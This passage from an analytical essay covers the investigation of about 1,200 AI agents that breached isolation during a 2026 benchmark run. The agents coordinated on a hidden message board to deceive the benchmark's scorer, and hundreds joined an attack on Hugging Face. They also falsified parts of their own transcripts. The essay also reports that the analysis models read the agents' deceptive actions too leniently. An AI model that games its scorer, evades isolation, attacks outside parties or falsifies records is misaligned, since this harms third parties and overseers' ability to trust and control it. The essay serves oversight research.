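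Defenders of narration can accept all these criticisms and argue that a narrator only needs to propose hypotheses for other methods to test. Yan and colleagues did this when a keyword search confirmed the duplicate diary entries their features had pointed to, and AXIS does it by letting a language model query a driving simulator. Many of the hypotheses can be wrong as long as testing them takes little compute. Testing ten suspects with 100 re-runs each, plus 100 unchanged runs for comparison, takes 1,100 runs, while testing all 1,200 agents takes about 120,000.

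This is probably the best use of narration in large populations, but it requires a way to test the hypothesis. If nobody can re-run the agents and the logs are incomplete, the hypothesis remains only a plausible story. Testing also doesn't reveal what the narrator missed. Investigators could estimate how much it misses by adapting a method from *BabelJudge*, which damages good transcripts in known ways and checks whether a judge detects the damage. They could plant 20 pairs of transcripts like those of A and B in the record and count how many the pipeline finds. If it finds only five, its failure to report any real pairs is weak evidence that there are none.

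## The investigation of about 1,200 OpenAI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of language-model agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators later examined.

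No person had given these agents a common plan, so the incident is a hard, realistic test of explanation at scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and, in unusual detail, what went wrong during the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis is 91 pages long and came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

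### Six days and $400,000

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and reassembling them left about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

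Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, the whole set had 2.6 billion tokens, or nearly 2 billion words. One person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read it, so language models did most of the reading. The main one was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The investigators used about $400,000 of free model credits, about $308 per transcript. At that rate, 100,000 transcripts would cost about $31 million.

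By the last visit, OpenAI allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute. Models could then read 2.6 billion tokens in less than seven minutes, so reading speed was no longer the main obstacle. The investigators' models, which they called analysis agents, had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and three people had to decide how much of it to believe.

### How the analysis agents read the transcripts

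The pipeline resembled the general one for narration. The investigators chose twelve subjects, such as whether agents took part in the attack, helped one another without benefit to themselves, or considered alerting a human. For each subject, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections short enough to read at once. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, consulted some of the transcripts, and wrote its conclusions.

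These sweeps covered one transcript at a time, but board messages were often hard to understand without the context in which agents wrote and read them. The investigators therefore built a database of messages. From each stretch of transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on. A program then matched the messages some agents wrote with those that others read.

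This is a good way to find connections between agents without comparing every pair, because every matched message is a connection. In the earlier example, it would have found that agent B read agent A's maintenance notice, provided the model had listed the notice as important. It would miss connections between agents that affected each other without exchanging a message. The database also contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than were on the board. Wijk and colleagues think most of the excess came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

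To build a timeline, the investigators also needed to know when each action happened, but the transcripts had only approximate start and end times. They searched for moments when an agent had looked up the time, then used these to estimate the times of the actions in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test over-represents stretches with many known times, so errors are probably larger elsewhere. The estimates are accurate enough to show on which day a project began, but not always which of two agents had an idea first.

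### Estimating what the transcripts left out

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

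For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the two models involved that mentioned the board during the week of the incident. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. An analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of them and probably found the agent behind six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With 99 successes in 100, the lower end of the margin of error is about 94.6%, so "well over" is slightly too confident. The investigators estimate that the transcripts contain a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because some end early or have gaps.

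This check is one of the most useful parts of the investigation for studying large populations, because it requires only a second record that the transcripts don't depend on, and a sample of 100 messages is about as informative for a million messages as for 70,000. It works even if nobody understands the messages. But it measures only what is missing from one board, and the agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the same internal system. The investigators considered this plausible but did not examine it carefully.

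The larger set also left out the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board. Excluding them makes sense for a study of activity on the board, but it leaves no comparison group. The investigators could describe why agents joined the attack, but not how the agents that found the board differed from those that didn't.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

Despite these gaps, the investigators reconstructed the events in fair detail. An agent with an impossible task posted the first message on the main board on the evening of July 8, and within hours more than 50 agents were using it. By July 10, most messages concerned large projects to deceive ExploitGym's automated scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects and accelerated on July 11. Early the next day, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, and the investigators could not determine why.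 Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

The projects depended on a mistaken belief. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce correct answers anyway, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. The transcripts showed what the agents believed, but the investigators needed information from OpenAI about the scorer to learn that the belief was false.

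The investigators also asked analysis agents to tag the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack, all during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
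| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These results led Platformer, a technology newsletter, to acknowledge that it had been wrong about the agents' motive for the attack since the incident first became known. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, rather than steal answers. The table supports this only weakly, because 97 and 89 are close. Stronger evidence comes from an analysis agent, which judged that around 60 agents were primarily motivated by the scorer and around 30 by solutions or other agents' records. But the investigators say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the analysis agent's tags carefully. The agents' written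 reasons may also differ from their real ones, as Du and colleagues found in experiments with smaller models.

### The coordinator

One agent had the same task as the agent that started the board but a much larger budget. It took over that agent's notes on the morning of July 9 and then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of those agents passed work on to others. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board.

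In a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine belonged to agents that had at some point received assignments downstream of this coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. But the result shows how a random panel can help find a single coordinator, because a panel that misses the coordinator is still very likely to include several agents that received its assignments. If 30% of agents did, a panel of ten would miss all of them only about 3% of the time. Tracing the assignments back to their source, however, requires the messages and transcripts in between, which a small panel doesn't include.

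This one agent does not explain the whole incident. Many agents were already working on the same projects before it gave them assignments, and it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol identified eleven other agents as the most important coordinators. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. One of them reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This looks more like the spread of a convention than obedience to a leader, although nobody tested that idea by fitting a group-level model to the data.

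### A name mistaken for a phase

The coordinator's name began with "PHASEONE", which it took from the program in its task. During their first two visits, the investigators thought this word referred to a phase in one of the agents' large projects. The mistake was understandable because the messages were full of abbreviations, but it had serious consequences. Someone who mistakes an agent's name for a stage of work may see the word in many assignments without noticing that one agent sent them. The investigators needed the larger set of transcripts to trace nearly any message to its writer and become confident that a name usually belonged to a single agent.

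The analysis agents also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims were wrong, though it did find real conflicts between agents.

The classifiers were also unreliable in places. An analysis agent defined 56 kinds of work, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages into them. It was so unreliable at separating two broad kinds of attempt to deceive the scorer that the investigators merged them. Merging them avoids false precision but hides how much effort went into each. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Another sweep missed several cases that the investigators had found in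 other ways. That sweep's estimate of the share of agents interested in cheating ranged from 20% to around 50%, depending on how strictly the classifier applied the definition.

The investigators used simple text patterns to sort the 1.2 million board entries into types, and classified about 93% of them. That rate is high mainly because 87% of all entries were file fragments, most of which are relatively easy to recognise. The patterns classified only about 46% of the rest, although the investigators suspect that most of the unclassified entries were also parts of files. They measured errors in their timestamps and coverage but did not publish an overall error rate for the twelve sweeps, so it is hard to know how far to trust a count from one of those sweeps, such as the 700 attackers.

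Perhaps the most worrying errors were errors of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described an agent's deceptive action against Hugging Face without making clear that the action was malicious. The investigators asked a second analysis agent, another copy of the model, to review the case, and it was even more lenient. It replied that the first might have made the action sound too concerning, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

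Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

### Scale or access

Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis, relying heavily on AI output. In a post on X about the investigation, he concludes that good approaches for understanding or overseeing such swarms of agents don't yet exist. He writes that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but the incident was still not easy to understand. Each agent doing the analysis could read only a tiny fraction of the data, and many of their reports were wrong, overconfident, hard to follow or missing important details.

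He also points out that the investigators learned the most important parts of the story late. They discovered the coordinator's role and the broad structure of the projects only on their third visit, and in many cases understood them properly only on the last day of that visit. This is strong evidence that the investigation was difficult, but the reason is less clear because several things had changed by then.

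| Visit | Transcripts available | Model use allowed, tokens per minute | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | 40 million | Too uncertain about the data to draw firm conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 180 million | Basic types of message mapped, but unsure how sophisticated the coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 400 million | Most messages traced to their writers, and the main projects and coordinator identified |

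The investigators probably took so long to find the coordinator more because of limited access to transcripts than because of scale. The smaller set of transcripts contained less than a third of the relevant activity. The events became clearer when the investigators had more than four times as many transcripts, though by then they also had more experience and could use ten times as much computing per minute as at the start. Someone who received all the transcripts on the first day might have found the coordinator much sooner.

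The unread analysis better illustrates a problem of scale. The investigators had little time to read or use the sweeps' results on joint projects and team structures, or the final results on evading security checks, though these subjects were central to what they wanted to explain. More people, rather than more data or faster models, would have helped. But if the number of pages grows with the number of agents, a population ten times larger would need either ten times as many readers or much shorter reports.

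The models' lenient readings don't stem from the size of the population or a lack of access, since the same model could misjudge a single transcript in the same way. Scale makes such errors more harmful because people can check a smaller share of the results. The investigators read many messages and transcript passages themselves, but analysis agents had usually chosen those passages, which made wrong interpretations easier to spot than omissions.

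The investigators also lacked the access to test some possible causes. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't re-run the model under changed conditions to see whether the attack would still have happened if there had been no coordinator, or if every task had been possible. They think the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent could not have achieved alone, but say it is hard to know, without further experiments, how difficult some of these were.

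Even with the model, researchers could not have replayed the whole incident, but they could have run smaller tests. For example, they could have restored one agent to the moment it found the board, shown it the recorded messages with or without the coordinator's assignments, and counted how often it joined the attack. A few hundred such runs in a sealed copy of the environment could have shown whether the assignments mattered more than seeing other agents take part, though they would not have explained the behavior of the entire group.

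### Objections to the investigation

Critics objected that OpenAI had defined the scope too narrowly. OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions about topics such as the agents' reasoning and collaboration. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had previously set out what a thorough investigation should cover, including the conditions of an incident and the safeguards in place. The seven questions were similar to several on METR's list, but they left out whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

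The dates matter because OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned boards during training since May. In a transcript from June 26, an agent discovers a board that other agents were already using. OpenAI erased that board on July 6, two days before the main board of the July incident appeared. The investigation can therefore explain how a particular board grew, but little about why these models so readily created and used one. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also describes the investigation as covering only a small part of the episode.

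Some critics also argued that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information before publication. OpenAI limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators had included more than 100 in their private report, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. METR took no payment apart from the model credits, and the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But they acknowledge that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. None of this shows that the findings are false, but the account is difficult for outsiders to check because they have to rely on the investigators' word for much of the evidence.

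The investigators shared the critics' concern about using GPT-5.6 Sol, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They found no instance in which it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. In *Digital pantograph*, Sloan imagines a model that reads all 1.2 million messages from related models and reports nothing wrong. The analysis agents did report a great deal of misconduct, but more selective omissions would be harder to detect. Repeating some of the sweeps with another developer's model, or planting known cases in the transcripts, would have helped estimate how much GPT-5.6 Sol left out, whether by mistake or on purpose.

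Sloan also argues that a model asked questions about documents will answer only those questions, whereas a person who reads them will also think of new ones. The investigation partly supports this. The first sweep for deception missed the falsified passages, and the investigators added a dedicated sweep only after following up on the first sweep's results. But analysis agents did most of the follow-up, so models can help people find new questions if someone pursues odd results.

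Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two opposing interpretations of the same facts. One treats the incident as the beginning of an autonomous machine civilisation, and the other as an ordinary security failure caused by weak isolation and excessive permissions. Weak isolation explains how the agents could communicate, but not why they volunteered for experiments that risked their own tasks. Words such as "collective" and "sacrifice" in the agents' reasoning don't establish that they had anything like a society. The investigators had few ways to test such interpretations because they could not re-run the agents under other conditions.

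Greenblatt still thinks the investigators learned the overall story and gained a good general understanding of the agents' reasoning on some important subjects, such as whether they knew their actions were unwanted. He expects later incidents to be harder to investigate because he thinks AI agents' ability to pursue large, harmful projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand them. These agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language and were in most respects not much more capable than people. The investigators also had no strong reason to think their analysis agents would try to sabotage the work. If future agents reason more in internal activations, even a complete set of transcripts may omit most of what an investigator needs.
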